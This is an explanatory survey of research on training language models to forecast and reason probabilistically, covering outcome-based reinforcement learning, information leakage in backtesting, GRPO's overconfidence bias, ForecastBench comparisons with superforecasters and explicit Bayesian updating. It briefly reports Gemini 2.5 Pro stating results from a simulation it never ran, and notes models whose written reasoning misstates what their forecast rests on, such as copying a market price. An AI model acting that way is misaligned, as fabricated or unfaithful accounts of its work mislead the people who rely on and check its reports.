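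None of these gives a probability that the contested claim is true. A pure value judgment may have no such probability. Disputed factual claims are easier to handle when they imply something observable by a certain date, because the outcome can then serve as the label.

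## Training on predictions that the world later settles

The outcome of the predicted event determines a forecast's label. A rater's preferences do not affect whether a parliament confirms a nominee by Friday, so a forecaster gains nothing from flattery or confident wording. A model also cannot have memorized an outcome that came after its training data ended. A widely read forecast can influence the event it predicts, but few forecasts have that much reach.

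Waiting for events would make training very slow. Most researchers therefore use backtesting, in which the model forecasts events that have already happened but that came after its training data cutoff. They can score each forecast immediately, but they have to keep later information away from the model, and it can leak in at almost every step.

### From a news article to a scored forecast

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) automated the whole process in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*. They collected 248,321 news articles from June 2023 to April 2025, and a language model wrote three questions about each. Every question had background, a rule and a date for settling it, and a short answer copied from the article. A typical question is who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025, and the answer is Yulia Svyrydenko. A second model rejected questions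 that the article did not clearly settle, kept the best one per article, and rewrote wording that gave the answer away. About 52,000 questions, or 7%, passed all the filters.

The rewriting was essential because more than 40% of the selected questions contained the answer word for word, although the instructions forbade it. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the model a worse forecaster, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question. Training helped once the researchers removed these leaks, and applying all the filters gave better results with a third as many questions.

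The forecasting model needs recent news as evidence, but only from before a fixed date. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of leak: later information in the material a model receives, and outcomes already stored in its weights from pretraining.

Search engines cause the first kind, because publishers update old articles and later events can affect how results are ranked. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of earlier analyses, describes a system that had a Brier score of 0.093 on 177 past questions, slightly better than the human crowd's 0.095. The review gives three reasons to doubt this result: wrong dates in Google's index may have let later articles through, the system beat the crowd only after a statistical correction that was not applied to the crowd's forecasts, and an informal check on other questions failed to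 reproduce the result.

Chandak and colleagues use a fixed monthly archive of news instead of search engines, and take articles only up to one month before the question's resolution date. That date can be wrong when a newspaper reports an event late, so for their test questions they searched for the earliest report and checked the results by hand.

Leaks through the weights are harder to exclude. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) state in *Future-as-Label* that all their training events resolved after the knowledge cutoff of their model, Qwen3-32B. But Chandak and colleagues found no official cutoff for the Qwen3 models, and the models gave inconsistent dates when asked, so they tested only on events after the weights were released in April 2025. Turtel and colleagues' test forecasts begin in February 2025, so the model's original training data may have included a few of the outcomes,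 although that would also have helped the version without their training.

Finally, Turtel and colleagues use a separate language model to determine what happened. This model has access to later news but not to the forecasts, so its mistakes add noise to the labels but cannot systematically favor forecasts for their writing style, as a human rater's mistakes can.

### How much training on outcomes helps

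Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 yes-or-no questions generated from news. The model made four forecasts per question, and the reward was the logarithmic score. They tested it on 500 later questions of the same kind and on 293 that people had written for Metaculus, a forecasting website.

| Model | Metaculus Brier | Metaculus ECE | Generated questions Brier | Generated questions ECE |
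|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| Median of seven untrained forecasts | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on outcomes | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |

The untrained model did about as well as a forecaster who always says 50%, which scores 0.25. Training improved its score substantially, and the trained model also beat a model seven times its size. It probably learned more than how often such events happen, because a forecaster who gave every Metaculus question the same probability could match the trained model's score of 0.179 only if fewer than about 23% of the questions, or more than about 77%, had resolved "yes".

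Chandak and colleagues' questions are open-ended, so the model has to propose an answer as well as a probability. When they used the RLCR reward, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of its responses. Under that reward, a guess with honest confidence earns more on average than "Unknown", but the difference is tiny on hard questions. For example, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns an average of 0.0025. They added a second point for a correct answer, which raises that average to 0.0525 while still giving the model the highest expected reward for reporting its honest confidence. "Unknown" fell to about 4% of responses, and accuracy rose.

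Their final model, with 8 billion parameters, had a better Brier score than the much larger gpt-oss-120b on 302 later questions. Its calibration also improved on SimpleQA and on two sets of exam questions, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, none of which involve forecasting. This transfer matters more for ordinary answers than the forecasting scores. But transfer was limited even within forecasting, since training only on open-ended questions did not improve the model's forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus.

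In both projects the researchers chose the evidence. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) instead had the model search for evidence during training, so the reward also shaped how it searched. The researchers used 2,113 settled questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. A contract's price serves as the crowd's probability, and the researchers hid it from the model. To guard against leaks, they blocked a list of websites, checked for dates after the cutoff, and had a language model judge each search result.

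The trained model, a version of Qwen3.5 that uses 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters at a time, scored 0.254 on 265 later questions. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256 with the same tools, at about twenty times the cost. Afifi and colleagues describe this result both as beating the frontier and as a near-tie. Both models would have done slightly better by answering 50% every time, and the market price scored 0.189. On the 104 questions where the market was least certain, the trained model led Opus 4.5 by more (0.274 against 0.281), but answering 50% would again have scored better than both.

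The test questions are hard because the researchers left out any that market traders considered nearly settled. The search filters also removed legitimate evidence. When Opus 4.5 was forecasting whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran, two of its three searches returned nothing, and the filter rejected a Wikipedia page on the negotiations because it mentioned a date one week after the cutoff.

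Training improved calibration, lowering expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.185 to 0.128. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the untrained model submitted forecasts for only 79% of the questions and the trained model for nearly all of them.

More capable models with a better archive still forecast less accurately than the market. In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) built an environment that replays 1,568 Polymarket events on successive dates, with 18.8 million dated news articles to search. They tested 12 models on 230 of the events and scored the forecasts on Brier's original scale, which runs from 0 (best) to 2. Access to the archive helped every model. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.546, compared with 0.498 for the market and 0.771 for giving each option the same probability.

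The models' forecasts also improved less than the market's as events unfolded. Between the first and last third of an event, the models' average score improved from 0.670 to 0.606 with the archive and stayed at about 0.77 without it. The market's score improved from 0.597 to 0.438, though traders may have had information that the archive lacks.

Ye and colleagues then fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter model to imitate a larger model's research sessions. Its score improved from 0.924 to 0.749, where lower is better. Before fine-tuning, the model did worse than it would have by assigning every outcome the same probability, and most of the gain only closed that gap. The fine-tuned model did slightly better than equal probabilities.

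### Why a single outcome is a noisy label

The best forecast for a fair die landing on six is 1/6, but each roll either lands on six or doesn't. So on any single roll, some forecast that is too high or too low will score better than 1/6.

Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening, and compare forecasts of 0.6 and 0.9. If the event happens, their Brier penalties are 0.16 and 0.01, so the overconfident forecast scores better. If it doesn't, the penalties are 0.36 and 0.81. The 0.6 forecast's penalty is lower by 0.09 on average, but it is higher 60% of the time. It takes about 43 such questions before the average difference is twice its standard error. If the label were the true probability, 0.6, rather than the outcome, the 0.6 forecast's penalty would be lower by 0.09 on every question.

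Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, tested how much this noise hinders learning, using school arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75. A small model was trained either on the answer itself or on a random yes or no, where the answer set the percentage chance of a yes. After 512 examples, the model gave the original answer about 75% of the time when trained on answers and about 65% when trained on the random labels. A model rewarded only for correct formatting reached about 67%, so at this scale training on the noisy labels was no better than rewarding formatting alone.

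Nobody knows the true probability of a real event, so Levy used market prices from Polymarket's 512 busiest questions as training labels. The trained Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, predicted the prices more accurately than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had not been trained to do so. Their average logarithmic penalty was 0.31 to 0.42, compared with 0.62 for Claude. Levy measured this penalty against prices rather than outcomes, so the result doesn't show that the small models forecast events better.

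When Levy trained on outcomes, the models ended up answering 50% to every question. Turtel et al. and Chandak et al. succeeded with outcomes, but they used at least ten times as many questions as Levy had market prices. Prices seem to be the more efficient label when questions are scarce, but a model trained to match them also learns the market's mistakes, which only outcomes can correct.

### How GRPO can reward overconfidence

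Noise should average out over many questions, but one common step in training turns it into a bias. In its original form, GRPO, the algorithm behind most of these experiments, compares the responses in a group by calculating

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Training makes responses with a positive $A_i$ more likely.

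A group might contain only the two forecasts from the last example, the honest 0.6 and the overconfident 0.9. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the overconfident forecast gains a little when the event happens and loses three times as much when it doesn't, so training favors the honest one. With the division, the higher-scoring forecast in a group of two always gets +1 and the other gets −1, regardless of the gap between their scores. The overconfident forecast scores higher when the event happens, which is 60% of the time, so its average is now +0.2 and the honest forecast's is −0.2.

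Larger groups weaken the effect but do not remove it. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, show that the effect also reinforces itself. As forecasts move toward 1, their rewards spread out more when the event does not happen, and dividing by that spread shrinks the penalties that should have kept the forecasts from rising. On a mathematics problem the correct answer never changes, so the division affects how much the problem counts in training but not which answer training reinforces.

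They tested this on simulated questions with known probabilities and on data from gene-editing experiments, where Qwen3-4B predicted whether switching off a gene would strongly affect a cell. RLOO and PPO are two other reinforcement learning algorithms that do not divide by the standard deviation.

| Algorithm | Simulated ECE | Gene ECE | Gene AUROC | Gene accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
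| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

On the simulated questions, GRPO drove every forecast to the highest or lowest value available. Accuracy was almost the same for all four methods, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

Turtel et al. and Chandak et al. left out the division. Levy kept it, but expressed regret in a note added in October 2026, saying that this choice weakens the thesis's results on outcome-based training. The division doesn't obviously explain those results, though, because it pushes forecasts toward 0 and 1, while Levy's models settled on 50%.

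### Have AI systems caught up with superforecasters?

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Half of its questions come from data series such as stock prices, and half come from prediction markets and similar platforms.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. On the market questions, a system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast. The p-value for a difference in overall accuracy was 0.41, so the data are compatible with equal skill but do not prove it. The institute warned that it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and that the comparison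 relies on a statistical extrapolation.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the answer, directed much of its criticism at that extrapolation. In *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, from April 2026, it had already objected that the superforecasters answered a large batch of questions once, under time pressure, without working in teams. AI systems answer different, later questions, and their developers know which data series to prepare for. In *Not So Fast*, a reply to the July announcement, the company added that many market questions, such as whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record, need little judgment about new situations.

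Good Judgment's most serious objection is that forecasters can copy the market price. ForecastBench shows them the price, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of 423,396 market forecasts, found that 442 of 527 forecasters did significantly worse than the market, and that none did significantly better after correcting for multiple tests.

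The scores use the price on the day forecasts were due, although Dominus describes this as a comparison with the price that forecasters were shown. The due-date price is ten days newer and somewhat more accurate, so the test is stricter than that description suggests. On the benchmark's scale, where always saying 50% scores 50, copying the price shown would score about 71. Superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6, while three quarters of the leaderboard scored no better than copying would.

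The superforecasters also saw the market price, so parity on these questions means that they and the best AI system improve on that price by about the same small amount. It is weak evidence of how well either would forecast without a price. The institute's own baseline models scored 51.5 when they were not given one.

The institute announced a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December. The best substitute is a live contest on Metaculus, where people and AI systems forecast the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot. These results resolve the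 complaint about an outdated human baseline and make near-parity on questions of this kind quite credible.

AI's forecasting ability is less certain on other kinds of question. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI matches top humans on traditional questions but reports that about a year earlier it did significantly worse on conditional ones, such as how a Democratic election win would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Alexander adds that both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. Calibration learned from ordinary news may not hold in a field changing this fast.

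### A good forecast with bad reasons

Outcome training rewards the final probability, whatever reasoning came before it. Xu and colleagues warn that a coherent record of an agent's steps may not be faithful, and that this is especially hard to notice in forecasting, where nobody yet knows the right answer. For instance, a model can be well calibrated because it copies a market price, yet explain its forecast only in terms of politics.

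Afifi and colleagues' system prompts the model to record its current probability at each step, with the evidence for and against. This format, taken from Kevin Murphy's forecasting agent, makes the reasoning easier to follow. In one published record, on the question about Trump and Iran, the trained model reasoned as if the 2024 election had not yet happened, although the forecast date was June 2026. It searched for Trump's campaign positions, found no sign of diplomacy, and lowered its probability from 15% to 8%.

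The model then found an April 2026 article about ongoing negotiations and raised its forecast to 75%. It submitted 20% after noting that the talks ran through mediators, while the question required Trump to attend in person. No qualifying meeting took place, and the forecast earned a reward of 0.96 out of 1. A reader of the record can see both the early mistake and the correction, but the reward reflects neither. The model would have earned 0.99 if it had submitted 8% while still wrong about the year.

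## Teaching a model to update by Bayes' rule

Rewarding a model for accurate forecasts does not make the reasoning behind them checkable. To make it checkable, the model could write down its starting probability, state how much each piece of evidence should change that probability, and combine the numbers by Bayes' rule. In the methods below, the language model supplies those numbers and usually does the updating too.

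### What an explicit update shows

Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

The fraction is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more likely the evidence $E$ is if the hypothesis $H$ is true than if it is false. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of missing a deadline, or odds of 1 to 9. A supplier then reports a delay, with a likelihood ratio of 4, and a newspaper also reports one, with a ratio of 3. The posterior odds are $\frac{1}{9} \times 4 \times 3 = \frac{4}{3}$, or a probability of 57%.

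If the newspaper merely repeated the supplier's statement, its report adds nothing. Its ratio should then be 1, and the right answer is 31%.

A reader can check the multiplication and replace any number that looks wrong. For example, lowering the ratio for the supplier's report from 4 to 2 gives 40%. But the calculation doesn't show where the 4 came from, or whether the 3 measures only what the newspaper adds to the supplier's report. If the newspaper adds nothing, its ratio should be 1, and the result is 31% instead of 57%.

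Many real reports are neither copies of each other nor fully independent. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculate how much weight to give three agreeing reports from one source when each report is right 65% of the time. Dependence here is the correlation between whether one report is right and whether another is. The last column shows the result of applying their weights to a prior of 50%.

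| Dependence | Worth in independent reports | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 65% |

A common remedy for double counting is to tell the model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues tested this instruction on four models. They also told the models how reliable and how dependent the reports were. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases, and their mean squared distance from the exact posterior rose by 0.044. The rule itself produces almost exactly that much error, so their answers without the instruction must have been nearly perfect. GPT-6 Luna followed it in only 165 cases but moved closer to the exact posterior. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the instruction hurt when reports were independent and helped when they were copies.

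Outside such tests, nobody tells the model how dependent its evidence is. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that three AI agents that share a model family, a document collection or a tool may supply much less independent information than the number of messages suggests. The apparent source can also mislead a model. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found that a user's report of what a lookup tool had returned swayed most models nearly as much as the tool's own output.

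### Do a model's probabilities fit together?

Updating by Bayes' rule assumes that the model's probabilities are coherent, meaning that they obey the basic laws of probability. If a model gives the two teams in a match that can't be drawn a 60% and a 50% chance of winning, a bettor who treats those probabilities as fair prices will pay 0.60 and 0.50 for bets that each return 1.00 if that team wins. The bettor pays 1.10 in total and gets back 1.00 whoever wins. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and one exists whenever probabilities break the basic laws.

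Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this idea into ten automatic checks. They ask for each probability separately and measure the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the answers. A set of answers fails if the profit is at least what someone could make from probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 for an event and its opposite. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, often failed:

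| Check | Rule | Failures, market questions | Failures, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | $P(A) + P(\text{not } A) = 1$ | 58% | 52% |
| Paraphrase | Same question, same probability | 56% | 53% |
| Consequence | $P(A) \le P(B)$ if $A$ implies $B$ | 27% | 18% |
| Conjunction | $P(A \text{ and } B)$ is at most $P(A)$ and $P(B)$, and at least $P(A)+P(B)-1$ | 24% | 23% |
| Conditional | $P(A)\,P(B \mid A) = P(A \text{ and } B)$ | 41% | 66% |

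Newer models give much more coherent answers when they can see their earlier ones. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested three models on 30 sets of related forecasting questions. When the questions were asked in separate chats, the models gave incoherent answers to more than half of the sets for almost every combination of model and rule. Within one chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro was incoherent on 10% of the sets and Gemma 4 31B on one of the 30. A person who asks about an event today and its opposite in a new chat tomorrow may therefore get probabilities that do not add up to 100%.

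How a probability is read from a model also matters. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) found that the sum of Qwen3.8-27B's probabilities for a statement and its negation differed from 1 by 0.29 when they were taken from its first token, and by 0.12 when the model wrote them out. For Jev, a model that returns probabilities with its decisions, the difference was 0.06, but its probabilities for three mutually exclusive options that covered every case exceeded a total of 1 by 0.14.

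### Coherent but wrong

Coherent probabilities can still be inaccurate. A model that gives a 90% chance of snow in the Sahara tomorrow and a 10% chance of none is coherent, and a model that answers 50% to everything passes the negation and paraphrase checks. Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, made small models more coherent by training them on the models' own generated text, which adds no new facts about the world.

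Among the forecasters that Paleka and colleagues tested, those that did better on the conditional check also tended to have better Brier scores, with a correlation of 0.92 on market questions and 0.71 on news questions. For the negation check, the correlation was 0.60 on market questions and −0.36 on news questions. Part of the link may exist because stronger models are better at both tasks.

Making forecasts coherent is a more direct test. Paleka and colleagues had a program generate related questions, find conflicts among GPT-4o mini's answers, and adjust the answers to agree. The forecasts became more consistent on the rule used to adjust them, but they did not reliably become more consistent on other rules or more accurate.

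A small calculation suggests why. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to an event and 0.5 to its opposite, and a program changes these to 0.55 and 0.45. The sum of the two Brier penalties falls by 0.005 whether or not the event happens. This gain is tiny and applies only to the total. If the event happens, the penalty on the event's own probability rises from 0.16 to 0.20. Coherence checks can expose an error without an answer key, but they don't show which of the conflicting numbers is wrong.

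### Updating when the likelihoods are known

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compared models' updates with those Bayes' rule requires, and found closer agreement in larger and more capable models. Filbry and colleagues show how much written reasoning helps. They invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments, and gave each model the prior and every probability needed to calculate an exact answer. The model chose experiments, saw the results and stated a posterior.

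Without written reasoning, all five tested models ended up giving the true class at least 30 percentage points less probability, on average, than an ideal Bayesian. With reasoning, the three models that supported it came close to the exact posterior, and Gemma 4 31B identified proteins as well as the ideal Bayesian. Most of the remaining errors were in arithmetic.

In a harder version, the posterior had no formula and required a simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified this requirement, but when it couldn't run code, it sometimes reported output from a simulation it had never run. When it could run Python, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal Bayesian. A reader would need the code and its output to tell a real simulation from an invented one.

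A model also has to use a correct posterior when it gives advice. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked models separately for a probability and for a decision with stated costs. Even when given the probability, GPT-5.5 without reasoning made the best decision only 87% to 90% of the time. They also found that training a model to state better probabilities did not necessarily improve its decisions.

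### Imitating an ideal Bayesian

Bayesian teaching trains a model on examples of good updating instead of asking it to apply the formula. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) uses a flight-booking task. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user wanted. The flights differ in departure time, length, number of stops and price, and the assistant must infer how much the user cares about each.

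Because there are only 624 possible sets of preferences, a program can do the inference exactly. It starts by treating them all as equally likely and updates their probabilities after every choice. This ideal assistant was right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 45% to 51%, and several smaller models stayed near the 33% expected by chance.

Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned each of three small models in two ways. One version imitated an oracle that always recommended the flight the user wanted. The other imitated the ideal Bayesian, including its wrong guesses. They trained both versions only on flights, then tested them on flights, hotels and shopping for real products. The table gives accuracy after the final round.

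| Task | Model | Untrained | Imitating the oracle | Imitating the Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Flights | Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Flights | Qwen2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |
| Hotels | Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Hotels | Llama 3 8B | 41% | 56% | 65% |
| Hotels | Qwen2.5 7B | 36% | 48% | 59% |
| Shopping | Gemma 2 9B | 54% | 61% | 73% |
| Shopping | Llama 3 8B | 59% | 63% | 70% |
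| Shopping | Qwen2.5 7B | 43% | 66% | 69% |

The models learned more from the Bayesian's educated guesses than from the oracle's right answers. This is likely because the oracle's first recommendations depend on preferences the model has had no chance to learn, which makes them partly noise to the model, while the Bayesian's depend only on what the model can see. Levy's market prices may have had a similar advantage over outcomes as training labels.

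The Bayesian-trained models did better than the exact program when 500 human participants acted as users. People sometimes chose flights that didn't fit their stated preferences, which the program's assumptions did not allow for.

The trained model's recommendation alone does not reveal whether it updates its beliefs, so Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, looked for updating inside Gemma 2 9B. The Bayesian-trained version matched the ideal Bayesian's recommendation 84% of the time, and the oracle-trained version 69%. Simple probes could read estimates of the user's preferences from the middle layers of both. When the researchers inserted a different preference there, the Bayesian-trained model usually changed its recommendation when it should have, while the oracle-trained model did little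 better than chance. So the Bayesian-trained model bases its recommendations at least partly on its internal estimates.

Qiu and colleagues also had the models state their estimates, for instance by rating from 1 to 5 how much the user cared about price. In this small, well-defined task, a program that explicitly calculated recommendations from these ratings was generally more accurate than the models were when they made recommendations themselves.

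### Splitting a question into factors

*BIRD* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar division of labor to open questions, such as whether to build a charging station at a given site. A language model lists relevant factors, such as accessibility, and judges which outcome each factor's possible values support. A supporting value starts with a probability of 75%, a neutral one with 50% and an opposing one with 25%. The language model then rates how likely an outcome is under each of 128 random combinations of values, from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and a program adjusts the probabilities to fit these ratings.

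For a new site, the language model decides which values the description implies, and the program averages over the factors it leaves open. If $p_j$ is the probability of the outcome given factor $j$ alone, the combined probability is

$$P = \frac{\prod_j p_j}{\prod_j p_j + \prod_j (1-p_j)}.$$

The formula assumes that factors are independent, so two factors at 75% combine to give 90%. In the terms of the first example, each has a likelihood ratio of 3. But if the factors are "on a busy highway" and "many passing cars", they largely repeat each other, and the answer should be closer to 75%. Fitting to the ratings can shrink the probabilities of overlapping factors, but it cannot represent the overlap.

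Feng and colleagues report that BIRD's probabilities are 30% better than those a language model gives directly. This figure measures agreement with people about which of two conditions supports an outcome more strongly, so it does not measure calibration. On 350 such comparisons, BIRD with Llama 3.1 70B had an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.59, compared with 0.29 for GPT-4 and 0.33 for random guessing. GPT-4 reached 0.54 when it saw both conditions together. BIRD still scored 0.57 without the fitting step, so most of the gain came from the factors and the formula.

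On three sets of ordinary decision questions, BIRD beat chain-of-thought answers by about 1.5 points with Llama 3.1, but lost on two of the three with Llama 2. These comparisons leave out questions to which none of BIRD's factors applied. BIRD's clearer advantage is that a user can see and overrule the probability attached to each factor. The factors also show what information is missing. People preferred BIRD's follow-up questions 53% of the time and the language model's own 33% of the time.

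### Sampling reasoning in proportion to its probability

Bayes' rule can also apply to whole chains of thought. An earlier method, from Hu and colleagues (2024), treats the chain as a latent variable $Z$ that connects a question $X$ to a known answer $Y$:

$$P(Z \mid X, Y) \propto P(Z \mid X)\, P(Y \mid X, Z)$$

Suppose a model writes reasoning chains A, B and C 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and reaches the known answer from them with probabilities of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.05. Multiplying each pair gives 0.10, 0.27 and 0.01, which normalize to posteriors of 26%, 71% and 3%. Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to settle on whichever chain earns the most reward. Hu and colleagues instead trained a model to write each chain in approximate proportion to its posterior probability, so it keeps several explanations when several are plausible. The Explainer in the Scientist AI proposal has a related task.

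However, both factors in this formula come from the language model. A chain gets a high posterior if the model assigns it a high probability and it leads to the answer, so a fluent but false justification can also get a high posterior.

### Direct revision against explicit calculation

The most informative comparison of explicit and informal updating comes from forecasting. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes an agent that searches the web for up to ten steps and keeps a written belief state, which contains a probability, a confidence level, the main evidence for and against, and open questions. At each step, the language model reads the latest results and rewrites the belief state. It doesn't use a formula to compute the new probability from the old one, and Murphy calls the process only "Bayesian-inspired".

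Murphy tested the agent on 400 past forecasts from ForecastBench, averaging five runs for each. It scored 73.3 on the benchmark's scale, where higher is better. Cassi AI's system scored 70.8, and a simple baseline of market prices and historical frequencies scored 69.9. The agent was the only system tested that beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin overall.

Murphy also ran the agent without the belief state. Adding the belief state raised the score by 3.0 points with Gemini 3.1 Pro and by 2.0 points with Gemini 3 Flash. With GPT-5.4, the score fell by 0.4 points, which is compatible with no effect. The belief state also made repeated runs of the two Gemini models agree more closely on market questions. It may steady the agent's reasoning or lead it to better searches, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

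For the explicit version, Murphy replayed the same search results on 80 questions. Gemini 3 Flash rated from 0 to 10 how typical each batch of results would be if the event were going to happen, and separately if it were not. With ratings $r_1$ and $r_0$, the odds are multiplied by

$$\left(\frac{r_1+0.5}{r_0+0.5}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

The exponent $\alpha$ weakens the evidence to compensate for double counting. Ratings of 8 and 2 give a ratio of 3.4, which raises a probability of 10% to 27% at $\alpha = 1$ but only to 15% at $\alpha = 0.35$. The next table shows Murphy's results converted to Brier scores.

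| Method | Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability, no evidence | 0.136 | 0.117 |
| Explicit, each batch rated alone | 0.136 | 0.114 |
| Explicit, with the query and the written evidence | 0.123 | 0.097 |
| Explicit, best version | 0.117 | 0.103 |
| Direct revision by the language model | 0.088 | 0.083 |

The best explicit version rated short summaries of the results, taking earlier summaries and the written evidence into account. It achieved only about 40% of the improvement that direct revision did, even though Murphy chose $\alpha$ on the same 80 questions, which favors the explicit methods.

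The ratings are one likely cause. They measure how typical a text seems, which is different from its probability, and an 11-point scale records little about strong evidence. At $\alpha = 0.35$, even the most extreme ratings, 10 and 0, can raise a probability of 10% to only 24%, even if a search finds an official announcement that settles the question.

The best value of $\alpha$ was never above 0.35, which suggests that the search results overlapped heavily or that the ratings were exaggerated. A single exponent also discounts a report by the same amount whether it repeats another report or adds new evidence. In the deadline example, an exponent of 0.56 gives 31% in both cases. That is right if the newspaper copied the supplier, but the answer should be 57% if the newspaper had its own source. A language model that reads both reports can at least detect that one quotes the other.

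Direct revision can also correct an earlier interpretation. One question was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one run, the agent raised its forecast from 5% to 65% when it found the executive order on the name, and kept it there for seven steps. At the end it lowered the forecast to 28% without new evidence, because it took into account that the site used static map images, which someone would have to edit by hand. The site did not make the change in time. An explicit update has no step for such a correction, since each likelihood ratio stays fixed once the model has given it.

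Murphy also tried asking the model directly for the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, but its answers were exaggerated, often favored the wrong outcome, and did worse than the ratings. A better way to estimate likelihoods might still close the gap. Filbry and colleagues found that models can apply Bayes' rule almost exactly when given the likelihoods, so the weak point is probably the estimates rather than the arithmetic. But the result undermines the argument that explicit calculation must improve accuracy because Bayes' rule is optimal, since the rule is optimal only when the numbers put into it are right.

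The remaining argument for explicit calculation is that a reader can check it, but here it was considerably less accurate. A reader can partly check Murphy's belief state instead. In the WorldAtlas record, for example, a reader can see that the static maps lowered the forecast, but can't work out from the listed evidence why it fell to 28% rather than 10% or 45%.

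## Turning a question into a probabilistic program

A probabilistic program can represent how each report depends on the others, unlike Murphy's single discount for all evidence. The language model writes the program, which specifies the unknowns, how they affect the evidence, and the evidence observed. Separate software, called an inference engine, then computes the posterior.

### A program for an everyday question

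Suppose someone asks on a public holiday whether the local pharmacy is open, and two websites list it as open. A language model might write this program, in which `flip(0.3)` comes out true 30% of the time:

```
open   = flip(0.3)                    # open on a public holiday?
site_1 = flip(0.9 if open else 0.3)   # does site 1 list it as open?
copied = flip(0.5)                    # does site 2 copy site 1?
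site_2 = site_1 if copied else flip(0.9 if open else 0.3)

observe(site_1 = true)
observe(site_2 = true)
return probability(open)
```

The inputs are the two listings and the probabilities that the language model guessed. The simplest engine runs the program many times and discards every run that contradicts the observations. Out of 1,000 runs, both sites list the pharmacy as open in about 393. It really is open in about 257 of those, so the answer is 65%.

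A critic would probably dispute the line `copied = flip(0.5)`. The answer is 79% if the second site never copies the first and 56% if it always does. The critic can change the number and run the program again, or use the same program to compute how likely copying is, given that the sites agree (61%). The prior is also a guess, and raising it from 0.3 to 0.6 raises the answer from 65% to 87%.

The program alone determines the 65%, so it accurately shows how the figure was calculated, but not how the guesses behind it were made.

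### From hand-written programs to generated ones

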